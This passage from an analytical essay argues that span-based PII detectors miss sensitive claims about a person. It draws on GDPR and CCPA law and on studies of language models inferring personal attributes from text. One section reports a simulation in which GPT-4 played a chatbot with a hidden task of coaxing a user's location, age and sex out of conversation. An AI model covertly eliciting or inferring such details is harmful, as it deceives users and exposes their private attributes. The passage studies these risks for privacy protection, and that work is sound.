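A resemblance between two lists doesn't prove that one came from the other. Any developer who wanted to find personal details would probably think of phone numbers without reading HIPAA. A few connections are better documented. For example, the developers of deid_roberta_i2b2, a free model for clinical notes, trained it on the 2014 corpus and named it after that corpus.

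Presidio is connected to news annotation through OntoNotes, a large collection of news, broadcasts, conversations and web text that came later than CoNLL-2003. Presidio's default language library, spaCy, offers English models trained on OntoNotes. The OntoNotes label NORP covers nationalities and religious or political groups, and Presidio's default settings convert it to NRP. NRP is the only label in Presidio's standard list that comes close to a sensitive attribute. It covers religion but not health or sexual orientation because it derives from a general scheme for labelling names.

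The origins of other detectors are harder to establish. OpenAI describes Privacy Filter's training text only in general terms, which isn't enough to link the model to i2b2/UTHealth or CoNLL-2003. Similarly, a commercial service's labels may resemble HIPAA's without being derived from them.

### Personal data in European law

Presidio and Azure both describe their task as finding PII, but Krčo and colleagues point out that neither the EU's GDPR nor California's privacy law uses that term. Under Article 4(1) of the GDPR, personal data means any information about a person whom someone has identified or could identify. A name or phone number can make someone identifiable, but the definition also covers whatever else the text reveals about that person.

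Sentence C, "She is three months behind on her mortgage", is therefore personal data if the reader can tell from the rest of the document that "she" is Dana. The debt is part of that data, even though no detector in the previous section had a label for it.

Article 9 of the GDPR bars organisations from processing special categories of personal data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. These categories include data that reveal someone's race or ethnicity, politics, religion, philosophical beliefs or membership of a trade union. They also include genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation.

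Debt isn't on this list, so an organisation that holds sentence C must follow the GDPR's ordinary rules but doesn't need an Article 9 exception. A tool that used the special categories as its labels would find more than Presidio does but would still miss Dana's mortgage arrears.

The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so it probably wouldn't cover the colleague who tells a friend that Dana has cancer, though it would cover an employer who put the same sentence in Dana's file. It also doesn't apply to anonymous information. Krčo and colleagues say that in practice people have long taken this to mean removing direct identifiers and keeping the risk from indirect ones low. So a company that wants to anonymize its data can reasonably look for identifiers, even though the GDPR defines personal data so broadly.

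### When a partner's name reveals sexual orientation

The wording of Article 9 left some doubt about whether it covers facts that a reader has to infer. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in August 2022 in case C-184/20. Lithuanian law required heads of organisations that received public money to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published these declarations online, including the name of each person's spouse or partner.

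A partner's name isn't sensitive by itself, but the Court observed that readers could deduce both people's sexual orientation from it through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". It ruled that publishing data that could indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation counts as processing special category data.

This ruling fits sentence E, "Her ex-wife kept the flat", very closely. Readers have to deduce even less than in the Lithuanian case, where they had to guess the partner's sex from a name. An organisation that publishes E in a document about Dana is publishing special category data about her.

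Sentence D, "Dana spends every Thursday at the oncology day unit", is less certain because Dana may be a nurse or a visitor. The same court dealt with a similar uncertainty in its 2024 Lindenapotheke ruling, which concerned customers who ordered medicines from a pharmacy through Amazon. It held that their orders were health data even when the medicines needed no prescription, and even though a customer might have been buying for someone else. A reasonable probability that the medicine was for the customer was enough.

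By that reasoning, D could be health data even if nothing proves that Dana is a patient, unless the document makes it obvious that she works there. The ICO's distinction between a single appointment and a series of them also supports treating D as health data, although the ICO applies UK law and the Court's recent rulings don't bind British courts.

The table below shows how these rules apply to the four sentences, assuming readers can tell they are about Dana. The second column is for an American hospital using Safe Harbor, and the other two are for an organisation that holds the text and is subject to the GDPR.

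| Sentence | What Safe Harbor removes | Personal data under Article 4(1)? | Special category under Article 9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B. "Dana Whitfield has bipolar disorder." | The name | Yes | Yes, health |
| C. "She is three months behind on her mortgage." | Nothing | Yes | No |
| D. "Dana spends every Thursday at the oncology day unit." | The first name, and perhaps the weekday | Yes | Probably, unless the context shows that she isn't a patient |
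| E. "Her ex-wife kept the flat." | Nothing | Yes | Yes, sexual orientation |

### California's rule on inferences

The California Consumer Privacy Act explicitly includes inferences in its definition of personal information when a business draws them from other personal information "to create a profile about a consumer". The profile might reflect things such as the person's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. In a 2022 opinion, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded that this covers inferences a business generates internally, and that consumers who ask for their information are generally entitled to see them.

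Suppose a company reads D and adds "likely cancer patient" to Dana's marketing profile. Under California law, that entry is itself personal information. The same would be true of "likely to miss payments", which the company might infer from C. California's category of sensitive personal information includes health and sexual orientation. It also includes financial details such as account log-ins and card numbers with their security codes, but not debts in general.

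The law applies only to businesses that meet certain conditions, such as a minimum revenue, and its clause on inferences covers those used to build profiles. It wouldn't apply to a neighbour who writes down a guess about Dana's health. But a business within that scope can't treat a conclusion about someone as its own private opinion just because nobody supplied it.

### The EU's Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission nearly proposed a much narrower rule for sensitive data. A leaked draft of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify EU digital law, would have limited Article 9's protection of health, religion and most of its other categories to data that "directly reveals" them. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, a statement such as "I am Muslim" would have stayed protected, but a record of visits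 to a health clinic would have lost its protection.

In Dana's case, the change would have made the law treat stated and implied claims differently. B would have stayed in the special categories. D would have left them, and E probably would have too, depending on how courts interpreted "directly". IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act* quotes the lawyer Ruth Boardman, who called the draft a step back from the inference-based rule in Lindenapotheke.

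The Commission dropped the change from the proposal it published on 19 November 2025 (Brandstätter, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*, 2025). Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, 2025).

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its own position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data and added safeguards to a proposed exception for sensitive data in AI systems. The summary doesn't mention a return to the "directly reveals" test.

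The Council did add a provision on pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), such data could be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. If a hospital replaced "Dana Whitfield" with a code and sent B to such a recipient, the GDPR might not apply to the diagnosis for that recipient. Critics object that the provision narrows the definition in practice. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports the privacy group noyb's warning that user IDs and IP addresses would often fall outside the law.

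The exception for AI would give developers a reason to look for sensitive claims as well as identifiers. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May 2026, applies the exception to special category data that end up in a training set or model by accident. Developers would have to take measures to keep such data out and, in general, erase any they found. The exception wouldn't cover sensitive data that people type into a deployed system.

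None of this was law by late 2026. Members of the European Parliament had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. On 24 November, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported that negotiations with the Council could begin only once Parliament had adopted a position. Until the two agree on a change, C-184/20 still applies, and organisations covered by the GDPR have to treat E as data about Dana's sexual orientation.

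## Why a claim about a person cannot be found as a span

A detector with a label for every category in Article 9 would probably still miss "Her ex-wife kept the flat," which contains no word for gay or bisexual. A span is a single stretch of text, whereas a claim connects several pieces of information that may be sentences apart or that the reader has to supply.

### The parts of a claim

A claim has five parts: a person, an attribute, a value, a polarity and a degree of certainty. In sentence B, "Dana Whitfield has bipolar disorder," the person is Dana, the attribute is her mental health and the value is bipolar disorder. The polarity is positive, because the writer asserts that she has the illness rather than denying it. The writer doesn't hedge, so the certainty is high. Written out, the claim is

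(Dana Whitfield, mental health, bipolar disorder, has, certain).

A tool with labels for names and diagnoses would return two results for the same sentence:

(characters 0 to 14, PERSON) and (characters 19 to 35, DIAGNOSIS).

These results contain the person and the value, but nothing that connects them. They may come with scores, but the scores don't measure how certain the claim is. A score of 0.99 for DIAGNOSIS means the tool has high confidence that the words name an illness, but the writer may only be guessing that Dana has it.

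The parts of a claim can also lie in different sentences, as in this invented note: "Dana Whitfield saw a psychiatrist in May. He suspected bipolar disorder. Another doctor ruled it out." The tool would mark "Dana Whitfield" and "bipolar disorder", as in B, although this time Dana doesn't have the illness.

A longer span wouldn't solve this. A tool could mark all three sentences as one health claim, but they also reveal that Dana saw a psychiatrist, which she may want to keep private whatever the diagnosis. Privacy Filter's labelling scheme gives each word exactly one label, so two claims that share a word can't each have their own span.

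### Different claims with the same labels

The table shows what a tool with labels for names and diagnoses should find in seven variants of sentence B.

| Text | Labels | What it reveals about Dana's health |
|---|---|---|
| "Dana Whitfield has bipolar disorder." | Name, diagnosis | She has the illness |
| "Dana Whitfield does not have bipolar disorder." | Name, diagnosis | She doesn't have it |
| "Dana Whitfield may have bipolar disorder." | Name, diagnosis | She might have it |
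| "Her brother tells people that Dana Whitfield has bipolar disorder." | Name, diagnosis | Her brother claims she has it, and the writer may disagree |
| "In Act Two, Dana Whitfield learns that she has bipolar disorder." | Name, diagnosis | Nothing, if Dana is a character in a play |
| "Dana Whitfield lectures on bipolar disorder." | Name, diagnosis | Nothing |
| "She has bipolar disorder." | Diagnosis | She has it, if "she" is Dana |

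Six of the seven texts get the same two labels. Software for clinical notes can often mark a diagnosis as negated or uncertain, which would help with "does not have" and "may have". But it can only mark a diagnosis it has already found, so the text must name the illness. A negated claim can still be harmful, since a colleague who reads that Dana does not have bipolar disorder may wonder why anyone needed to mention it.

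Fiction is harder to recognise, because the only evidence that Dana is a character may be on the title page. Pronouns cause a similar problem. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone asking "Did you hear she's getting a divorce?" about a woman called Alice. The question is as private as one that names her, but software has more trouble recognising it as private. A program that links pronouns to names can help if Alice's name appears in the text, but not if the speakers named her only in person.

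An implied claim may have no suitable words to label. A developer could add a label for relatives, and the tool would mark "ex-wife" in sentence E. But it would also mark "ex-wife" in "His ex-wife kept the flat", where few readers would notice anything about the man's orientation. E is revealing only because "her" and "ex-wife" together refer to a marriage between two women.

Some implied claims also depend on what the reader knows. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) describes a man called Smith who tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom knows that people on dialysis have failing kidneys and concludes that Smith's are failing. Smith doesn't know this about dialysis, so he has disclosed an illness without realising it. Tom's inference depends on medical knowledge that no span in Smith's message contains.

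Even when people describe themselves directly, they may not mention a name or a place. Zaman and Garimella used a language model to filter out phrases such as "As a single mother..." from chatbot messages, because entity recognition misses them.

### Names in harmless texts

It might seem that a name label could at least serve as a warning that a text needs checking. But most texts that name someone are harmless. Suppose a company has 1,000 texts that each name someone, and 50 of them make a sensitive claim about that person. A detector that finds 98 per cent of names, regardless of what the texts are about, would give these results:

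| | Sensitive claim | No sensitive claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 980 texts, including 49 of the 50 sensitive ones. Its precision, the share of flagged texts that are sensitive, is therefore 5 per cent. A reviewer who picked texts at random would also find a sensitive claim in 5 per cent of them.

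A better name detector wouldn't improve precision. If it found every name, it would flag all 1,000 texts, and 50 of them would be sensitive. If it found only half of the names, it would flag about 500 texts, and about 25 would be sensitive. Precision is 5 per cent in both cases, because whether the detector recognises a name is unrelated to whether the text makes a sensitive claim.

A name label is more useful when many of the texts in a collection name nobody. If the company also had 9,000 recipes and product manuals that named nobody, the detector would correctly leave them unflagged, and sensitive texts would be ten times as common among the flagged texts as in the whole collection. The detector still couldn't distinguish a text that gives Dana's diagnosis from one that gives Dana's lunch order.

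### What a reader can infer without the name

Masking a name hides who a text is about, but it leaves clues that let a reader infer other things. Suppose a reader wonders whether the woman in a text has cancer. About 1 per cent of people like her have it, so the reader starts with odds of 1 to 99. In the text, she is off work every Thursday, has asked for advice about nausea, and has started wearing hats indoors.

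Each clue has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the clue is among people with the condition than among people without it. If half of the people with cancer take the same day off every week, and a tenth of other people do, the ratio for that clue is 50/10 = 5. Let the ratios for the nausea and the hats be 4 and 3. (All these numbers are invented.) Bayes' rule then multiplies the starting odds by each ratio:

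1/99 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 60/99.

The probability is the first number in the odds divided by the sum of both, so odds of 60/99 become 60/159, or about 38 per cent.

| Clues so far | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/99 | 1% |
| Off work every Thursday | 5/99 | 5% |
| Also asked about nausea | 20/99 | 17% |
| Also wears hats indoors | 60/99 | 38% |

The calculation doesn't use the name, so replacing "Dana Whitfield" with a placeholder changes none of the numbers. A first name can hint at someone's sex or age, which would affect the starting odds for some illnesses, but a word like "she" often gives the same hint.

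Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent, both among people who have the condition and among people who don't. Clues about one person often overlap. For example, someone who is off work on Thursdays probably also misses Thursday meetings, so a reader who counted both clues would count one absence twice.

Suppose the question about nausea has a ratio of only 1.5 once the reader knows about the Thursdays, and the hats then have a ratio of 1.2. The odds become 1/99 × 5 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 9/99, so the probability is about 8 per cent instead of 38. Multiplying the separate ratios can also give too low a probability. Plenty of healthy people take Thursdays off, feel sick or wear hats, but if hardly any do all three, the combination could be stronger evidence than the product of the separate ratios. A combined ratio of 120 would give a probability of 55 per cent. Masking the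 name would not change any of these probabilities.

Readers can also misinterpret a clue. The language model in Zaman and Garimella's study treated technical subjects as a sign that the writer was a man. This was one reason it mistook half of the women for men.

To protect Dana from the inference, a tool would have to remove clues. Under the original assumptions, deleting the mention of Thursdays would reduce the probability to 12/111, or 11 per cent. But some clues may be outside the text. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) shows ChatGPT's deep research feature finding the name of someone's cat in a comment in a web page's code. If a reader knows who the text is about and finds a similarly obscure clue to her health online, editing the text cannot remove that clue.

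### Where a secret begins and ends

A company that wants to remove clues as well as names has to decide which words to delete, and Brown and colleagues argue that there is often no clear answer. In their main example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce. Bob asks her about custody of her children and tells Charlie that she is getting divorced. Deleting Alice's message leaves both of Bob's, and deleting her whole conversation with Bob still leaves his message to Charlie.

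Brown and colleagues also ask whether a later description of Alice as "single" would be part of the same secret. They argue that anyone who tries to remove the secret from a text may either leave enough for a reader to infer it or delete so much that the text becomes useless.

They accept that masking is useful when private information is well defined and doesn't depend on context, such as a social security number in its normal format. But people can write even this sort of information in ways a pattern would miss, such as giving an email address as "first initial last name at gmail dot com".

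Part of their argument is out of date. In 2022, they thought existing algorithms couldn't connect a custody dispute to a divorce, but current language models can do this easily. Even a better model, though, can't use context it doesn't have, such as whether Alice has told her family or asked Bob to keep the news to himself.

The number of people who know something isn't a reliable guide to whether it's private. As Brown and colleagues point out, about 300 journalists spent a year discussing the Panama Papers, a leak of legal and financial documents about shell companies, before publishing anything. A tool that treated frequently repeated information as public would have exposed the investigation.

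### Who is telling whom

Contextual integrity, the best-known account of why context matters, holds that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits the setting. The goal isn't secrecy, since a patient who told her doctor nothing would get poor treatment. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) applies the theory to public surveillance.

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a flow of information with five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which information passes from one person to another, such as that the subject consents, that the recipient keeps the information confidential, or that the law requires disclosure.

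Suppose Dana's psychiatrist writes "Dana Whitfield has bipolar disorder" in a confidential letter to her family doctor. That is normal medical practice. If the psychiatrist sends the same five words to Dana's employer without her consent, it's a serious breach. A detector would return the same spans for both letters. The subject and the type of information are also the same, but the recipient and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information is shared) differ.

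For the same reason, a list of sensitive attributes wouldn't be enough by itself. Nissenbaum objects to theories that judge privacy by a single factor, such as whether information is sensitive. In support, she cites two large studies she conducted with Kirsten Martin, in which people judged invented scenarios. Participants considered all five parameters, and when a description omitted some, different people could interpret it differently.

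Software can sometimes get the missing parameters from outside the text. An email program, for example, can read the sender and recipient from the address line. Nissenbaum also accepts that designers can simplify in a closed setting such as a hospital, where they can usually assume the subject is a patient. But a detector that receives only a block of text has neither the address line nor the hospital's rules.

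### From ordinary facts to sensitive ones

People may have good reason to share the facts behind an inference and still object to the inference. Nissenbaum discusses the American retailer Target, which analysed customers' purchases to work out who was pregnant. Customers might accept that Target knows what they buy but be shocked that it knows they're pregnant. Companies tend to assume that permission to use purchase records covers whatever they infer from them. Nissenbaum argues that the rules for information about pregnancy should still apply to the inference, and that there may even be a case for stricter rules on the purchase records.

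Mainz, by contrast, argues that someone who obtains information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Smith chose to tell Tom about his dialysis, and Tom learned about kidneys from a textbook. If neither step wronged Smith, Mainz finds it hard to see how putting the two facts together could. He adds that if Tom did violate Smith's rights, it was merely by having a thought.

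This is persuasive about Tom's private thoughts, but a detector checks what someone has written down, often before other people read it. Mainz himself distinguishes having a racist thought from acting on it, and allows that the action may violate someone's rights. Similarly, Tom may be entitled to conclude that Smith's kidneys are failing, but it doesn't follow that he is entitled to email the conclusion to Smith's employer.

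In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt focus more on what organisations do with their conclusions. They observe that an inference can make ordinary data sensitive without changing the data's content.

The legal scholar Sebastian Schulz gives the example of a pizzeria that delivers to people in a drug treatment centre. He argues that the delivery records aren't sensitive unless the pizzeria intends to infer something about its customers' health. The address on the receipt is the same either way, so a detector that labels it as an address can't show whether anyone is using it to identify people with an addiction.

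Wachter and Mittelstadt want the level of protection to depend mainly on how an organisation uses data and how that affects people. They object to making sensitivity depend on the organisation's intentions or the reliability of the inference, because a postcode can stand in for ethnicity even if nobody means it to, and a company can treat someone badly because of a false conclusion. They also propose that organisations should have to justify high-risk inferences in advance by explaining why the data and the conclusion are appropriate and whether the method is accurate.

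Computer scientists have paid relatively little attention to inference. Mireshghallah and Li analysed 1,322 papers on privacy in AI and machine learning from 2016 to 2025. Attribute inference, leaks through AI agents and the gathering of scattered public facts together accounted for less than 8 per cent of them.

### When a claim without a name is harmless

Removing the name often makes these inferences harmless, because readers can't connect them to a particular person. This is why hospitals can leave diagnoses in masked notes for researchers who have no way to identify the patients.

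The reply works less well for small groups. Suppose a manager reads that one person in a team of six has bipolar disorder. If the manager had put each person's chance of having it at 2 per cent, that estimate rises to one in six, or about 17 per cent. The manager now has more reason to suspect five people of having an illness they don't have. If the text adds that the person joined in March, and only Dana did, the manager knows the person is Dana.

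Masking identifiers also fails when the reader already knows who the subject is. If Charlie and Bob have just been talking about Alice, Bob can tell Charlie about her divorce without naming her. Likewise, if Dana's bank sends her landlord a note that replaces the name with "PERSON" but gives the landlord's own address, the landlord can still tell whose mortgage is in arrears.

Sometimes the reader learns only later who a claim is about. Nissenbaum retells a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, in which a priest at a party mentions that the first person who confessed to him admitted to a murder. Another guest then arrives and says that he was the first person to confess to the priest. Anyone who heard both remarks knows that the guest is a murderer, even though the priest named no one and the guest didn't mention a crime. A detector that checked only the priest's remark would have found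 no name to mask.

Even truly anonymous data can affect people later. An insurer could use anonymous records to build a model of which everyday habits predict an illness, then apply it to named customers. Wachter and Mittelstadt want people to have better ways to challenge such a model once a company uses it to judge them, but they don't think people should have rights over anonymous data that nobody has applied to them.

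Finally, the reply doesn't apply when the name has to stay in the text, as in an employment reference. If Dana's reference mentions that she spends every Thursday at the oncology day unit, the writer can protect her only by removing or rewording that sentence. A detector that marks "Dana" gives the writer no reason to do so.

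## Experiments that remove identifiers and ask a model to infer the rest

The calculation about Dana's health in the previous section used invented numbers. Researchers measure what a reader can actually infer by giving a language model text written by one person, asking it to guess facts about that person, and checking the guesses. Some researchers mask the text first to see how much protection masking gives. The guesses are mostly about age, place, sex, occupation and income, but other experiments ask the model to find the person's name.

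### Guessing facts about Reddit users

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023, presented at ICLR 2024), Staab, Vero and colleagues ran an experiment that several later studies repeat or extend. They looked for eight attributes in 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status.

There was no list of correct answers, so two of the researchers read the comments and inferred the answers themselves. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 for certainty and for difficulty, and could use a search engine for the hardest ones. They could also see which Reddit forum each comment came from, which sometimes revealed the answer. Someone who posts in the Houston forum, for example, may well live in Houston. The models saw only the comments and their dates.

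The labelling took 112 hours and produced 1,184 labels, of which the researchers used the 1,066 they were most certain about. Their prompt told the model to act as an expert investigator playing a guessing game, reason step by step about each attribute, and give its three best guesses in order. A guess of an exact age counted as correct if it was within five years.

GPT-4 was the most accurate of the nine models. Its first guess was right for 85.5 per cent of the labels, and one of its three guesses was right for 95.2 per cent. It was most accurate on sex, at 97.8 per cent, and least accurate on income, at 62.5 per cent, though income had only 40 labels. The smallest of Meta's Llama 2 models scored 51 per cent and the largest 66 per cent.

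GPT-4 processed the whole dataset in less than half an hour for about $20. The researchers estimated that the human work cost roughly $2,250. A patient person could always have profiled a stranger this way, but few people would have paid to profile thousands.

### What the 85 per cent measures

GPT-4 might infer fewer than 85 per cent of these facts about an ordinary Reddit user. Staab and colleagues took comments only from 381 forums that they thought likely to reveal personal attributes, and they tested only facts that a human reader had managed to infer. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible facts, and the 1,066 labels cover about a quarter of them. GPT-4's correct first guesses cover roughly 22 per cent of the 4,160, but nobody scored its guesses about the unlabelled facts.

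The labellers also inferred the labels from the comments, and the Reddit users never confirmed them. Staab and colleagues had a second person label about a quarter of the dataset, and the two labellers agreed on 222 of the 246 answers they were both fairly sure of. That is good agreement, but two people can share the same wrong assumption, such as that anyone who writes about make-up is a woman.

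Another test in the same paper avoids this problem, though it covered only gender. It used tweets from a 2018 competition whose organisers supplied each author's gender, with equal numbers of men and women. GPT-4 correctly inferred the gender of 1,715 of 1,900 authors, or 90.2 per cent. The best competition entry, a system trained for the task, had scored 82.2 per cent on a different sample. So, at least for gender, GPT-4's accuracy reflects more than agreement with the labellers' assumptions.

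GPT-4 might also have seen the Reddit comments during training, so the researchers gave several models the beginnings of 720 comments and asked them to continue. The close matches were well-known jokes, web addresses and similar text that appears all over the internet, so memorised comments probably don't explain the results.

### The same comments after masking

Staab and colleagues then masked the comments with Microsoft's Azure language service and repeated the test. They deliberately used more labels than Azure's PII detector has, covering people, types of people (such as "husband"), places, organisations, events, addresses, dates, ages, sums of money, other numbers, phone numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses. The service replaced everything it detected with asterisks. They set a low confidence threshold of 0.4, so the service also masked doubtful cases.

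The researchers tested only the five attributes that the tool's labels covered: location, age, occupation, place of birth and income. Even after the tool was supposed to have removed every mention of a place, GPT-4 inferred location with about 55 per cent accuracy, down from about 86 per cent. The researchers report similar results for age, income and place of birth.

The next table shows the results by difficulty. The percentages are from the paper, and the counts in brackets follow from the label totals in its appendix.

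| Difficulty for a human reader | Labels | GPT-4 correct, original text | GPT-4 correct, masked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 187 | 85.0% (159) | 43.9% (82) |
| 2 | 174 | 78.2% (136) | 59.2% (103) |
| 3 | 95 | 77.9% (74) | 64.2% (61) |
| 4 | 38 | 84.2% (32) | 52.6% (20) |
| 5 (hardest) | 13 | 69.2% (9) | 61.5% (8) |
| All | 507 | 80.9% (410) | 54.0% (274) |

Masking therefore did help, reducing GPT-4's correct answers by 136, or a third. But 77 of those 136 were at the easiest level, where writers more or less state the attribute. One of the researchers' sample comments at this level includes "i am an enterpreneur [sic]".

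Two more sample comments differ in how hard it is to infer the writer's age. In both, someone from Ohio remembers watching the 1969 moon landing. In the easier version, the writer mentions being six at the time, so the reader only has to do the arithmetic. In the harder version, the writer says it is their only memory from first grade, so the reader also has to know how old first-graders are. A tool that masks ages would find the stated age but probably leave the mention of first grade.

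Accuracy fell sharply again at level 4. Staab and colleagues explain that these answers often depend on looking something up, such as the name of a local event, and the tool had masked many of those names. At level 5, accuracy fell by one answer out of 13, and 13 answers are too few to show whether masking works worse on the hardest clues. The results for levels 1 to 3 show the same trend more reliably because they are based on many more labels.

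### A comment with nothing to mark

In the researchers' best-known example, someone complains about "this nasty intersection on my commute" and says they "always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, which is known for hook turns, where drivers turn right from the left-hand side of the road.

The comment has no digits, so a pattern for phone or card numbers won't match it. It doesn't name a person, place or organisation, so Presidio and Privacy Filter should not flag it. Azure has a longer list of labels, but none fits unless the tool mistakes "intersection" for a location, and masking that word would still leave "hook turn" in place.

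A developer who added "hook turn" to a list of places would also need to add Singaporean slang, which reveals the location of the writer of another sample comment, and the names of Vancouver's train tickets, which reveal the location of a third. In a fourth comment, a Swiss student mentions having to do "RS" before university. RS is the army training that Switzerland requires of men, so a reader can infer the student's sex.

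The reader supplies the fact that connects an ordinary remark to an attribute, as in sentence D, "Dana spends every Thursday at the oncology day unit."

People may also give away clues when they are trying to be discreet. Staab and colleagues simulated this with two copies of GPT-4. One played a friendly chatbot whose hidden task was to learn the user's location, age and sex, and the other played a user instructed not to reveal them in an obvious way. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2 per cent of the time. For sex, the figure was 67.9 per cent, while random guessing would score about 50. No real people took part, so this is weaker evidence than the Reddit test.

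### SynthPAI, a dataset that researchers can share

Staab and colleagues didn't publish the Reddit comments because the dataset contained personal information about real people. This made it hard for others to check the results or test a better masking tool. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a dataset about invented people.

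SynthPAI is a dataset of 7,823 comments written by AI agents in 103 threads modelled on Reddit. GPT-4 first wrote 300 profiles, each with a writing style and values for the same eight attributes, and each agent received one profile. The agents were told to write comments that strongly reflected their profiles without stating the attributes. GPT-4 then marked what a reader could infer from each comment, and a person checked every comment. The dataset has 1,110 labels, all of which match the profiles.

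The SynthPAI comments look real, at least one at a time. Forty people tried to tell them from genuine Reddit comments and were right 51.9 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

GPT-4 was again the most accurate model, this time out of 18, with an overall accuracy of 76 per cent. The table compares its first guesses on the two datasets, without masking.

| Attribute | Reddit profiles | SynthPAI |
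|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 92.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 79.2% |
| Location | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Age | 78.3% | 69.4% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 73.9% |
| Education | 67.8% | 73.0% |
| Income | 62.5% | 66.7% |

Yukhymenko and colleagues say the overall score was lower partly because there were no easy cases. Real people sometimes put their age, city and salary in a single post, but the agents weren't allowed to. When the team masked SynthPAI with Azure, GPT-4 still inferred about half of the locations, close to the 55 per cent on Reddit.

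Researchers know the right answers about an invented person, but the clues are GPT-4's idea of how, say, a 40-year-old nurse in Leeds writes. If that idea is a stereotype, the invented nurse may be easier for another language model to profile than a real one. *AccretionLink* (2026), which also uses SynthPAI, warns that regularities in the generated text limit how far results apply to human writing. SynthPAI could also make the task too hard. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that its users post less often than real Reddit users and write much shorter posts.

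### Newer and smaller models

GPT-4 is now an old model, but researchers have repeated the test with many others. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) used SynthPAI and two other datasets to test a defence against models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Without the defence, open models inferred around half of the attributes correctly. That is below GPT-4's 76 per cent on SynthPAI, but it shows that someone can make these inferences with a free model.

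*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) compares ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models were generally more accurate than smaller ones from the same family, but Google's Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters was more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen3 with 14 billion.

Some inferences need only a simple statistical classifier rather than a chatbot. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained such classifiers on comments from Reddit users whose personality type, country of origin or gender they knew. The classifiers often beat a naive guess, but results varied a lot between forums.

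*Beyond PII* (2025), a study of how people judge and try to prevent such inferences, also supports the masking results. It concludes that tools for removing explicit details, such as names and cities, are not very effective against implicit ones, such as a landmark that reveals the city.

Some correct guesses may not come from clues in the text. *DAIQ* (2025) describes a test of whether models assign a gender or race to someone whose question contains no demographic information. A model may do so because of the topic or tone. If most people who ask about car engines in a dataset are men, a model that always answers "male" will score well on those questions without learning anything about the individual. Accuracy figures are therefore most informative when compared with the score for always guessing the most common answer.

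### Illness, sexuality, religion and debt

The eight attributes in the Reddit and SynthPAI tests don't include illness, sexual orientation, religion or debt. For sentence E, "Her ex-wife kept the flat," a model that answered "female" and "divorced" would get full marks for sex and relationship status. The tests have no question about Dana's orientation, so they wouldn't record whether the model had also inferred it. The income question comes closest to covering sentence C, but people with high incomes can fall behind on a mortgage.

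A paper may call an attribute "sensitive" even if it isn't a special category under Article 9 of the GDPR. One of the prompts in *GraphProfiler* (2026) asks a model to infer "one sensitive attribute" from a person's texts, and gives guidance for age, education, income, place of residence, occupation and place of birth. None of these is a special category, though a place of birth can suggest someone's ethnic origin.

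Staab and colleagues did test one attribute that Article 9 protects, which is race. In a side experiment with US census records, they asked GPT-4 to guess people's race from their local area, income, citizenship status and type of work. GPT-4 did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. For income, sex and place of birth, it almost matched models trained on about 100,000 records, but the researchers don't make the same claim about race. Because the experiment used a few structured facts about each person rather than free text, it shows that GPT-4 knows useful statistics about race, but it doesn't show how often GPT-4 could find the clues in a conversation.

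*InferPriv* (2026) is better suited to claims like those about Dana. The attacker model receives a single outgoing message from an AI assistant's user and may make up to three guesses about the writer's private attributes. The guesses aren't limited to a preset list, so they can include an illness or a debt as well as an occupation.

The attacker's instructions also require it to name the underlying attribute. If Dana's message asked a colleague to move their Thursday meetings and give her a lift home, "has cancer" would count as a private attribute, but "needs transport" wouldn't. The attacker must also distinguish the writer from relatives and other people, which would matter in sentence D, where Dana might be driving her father to his treatment.

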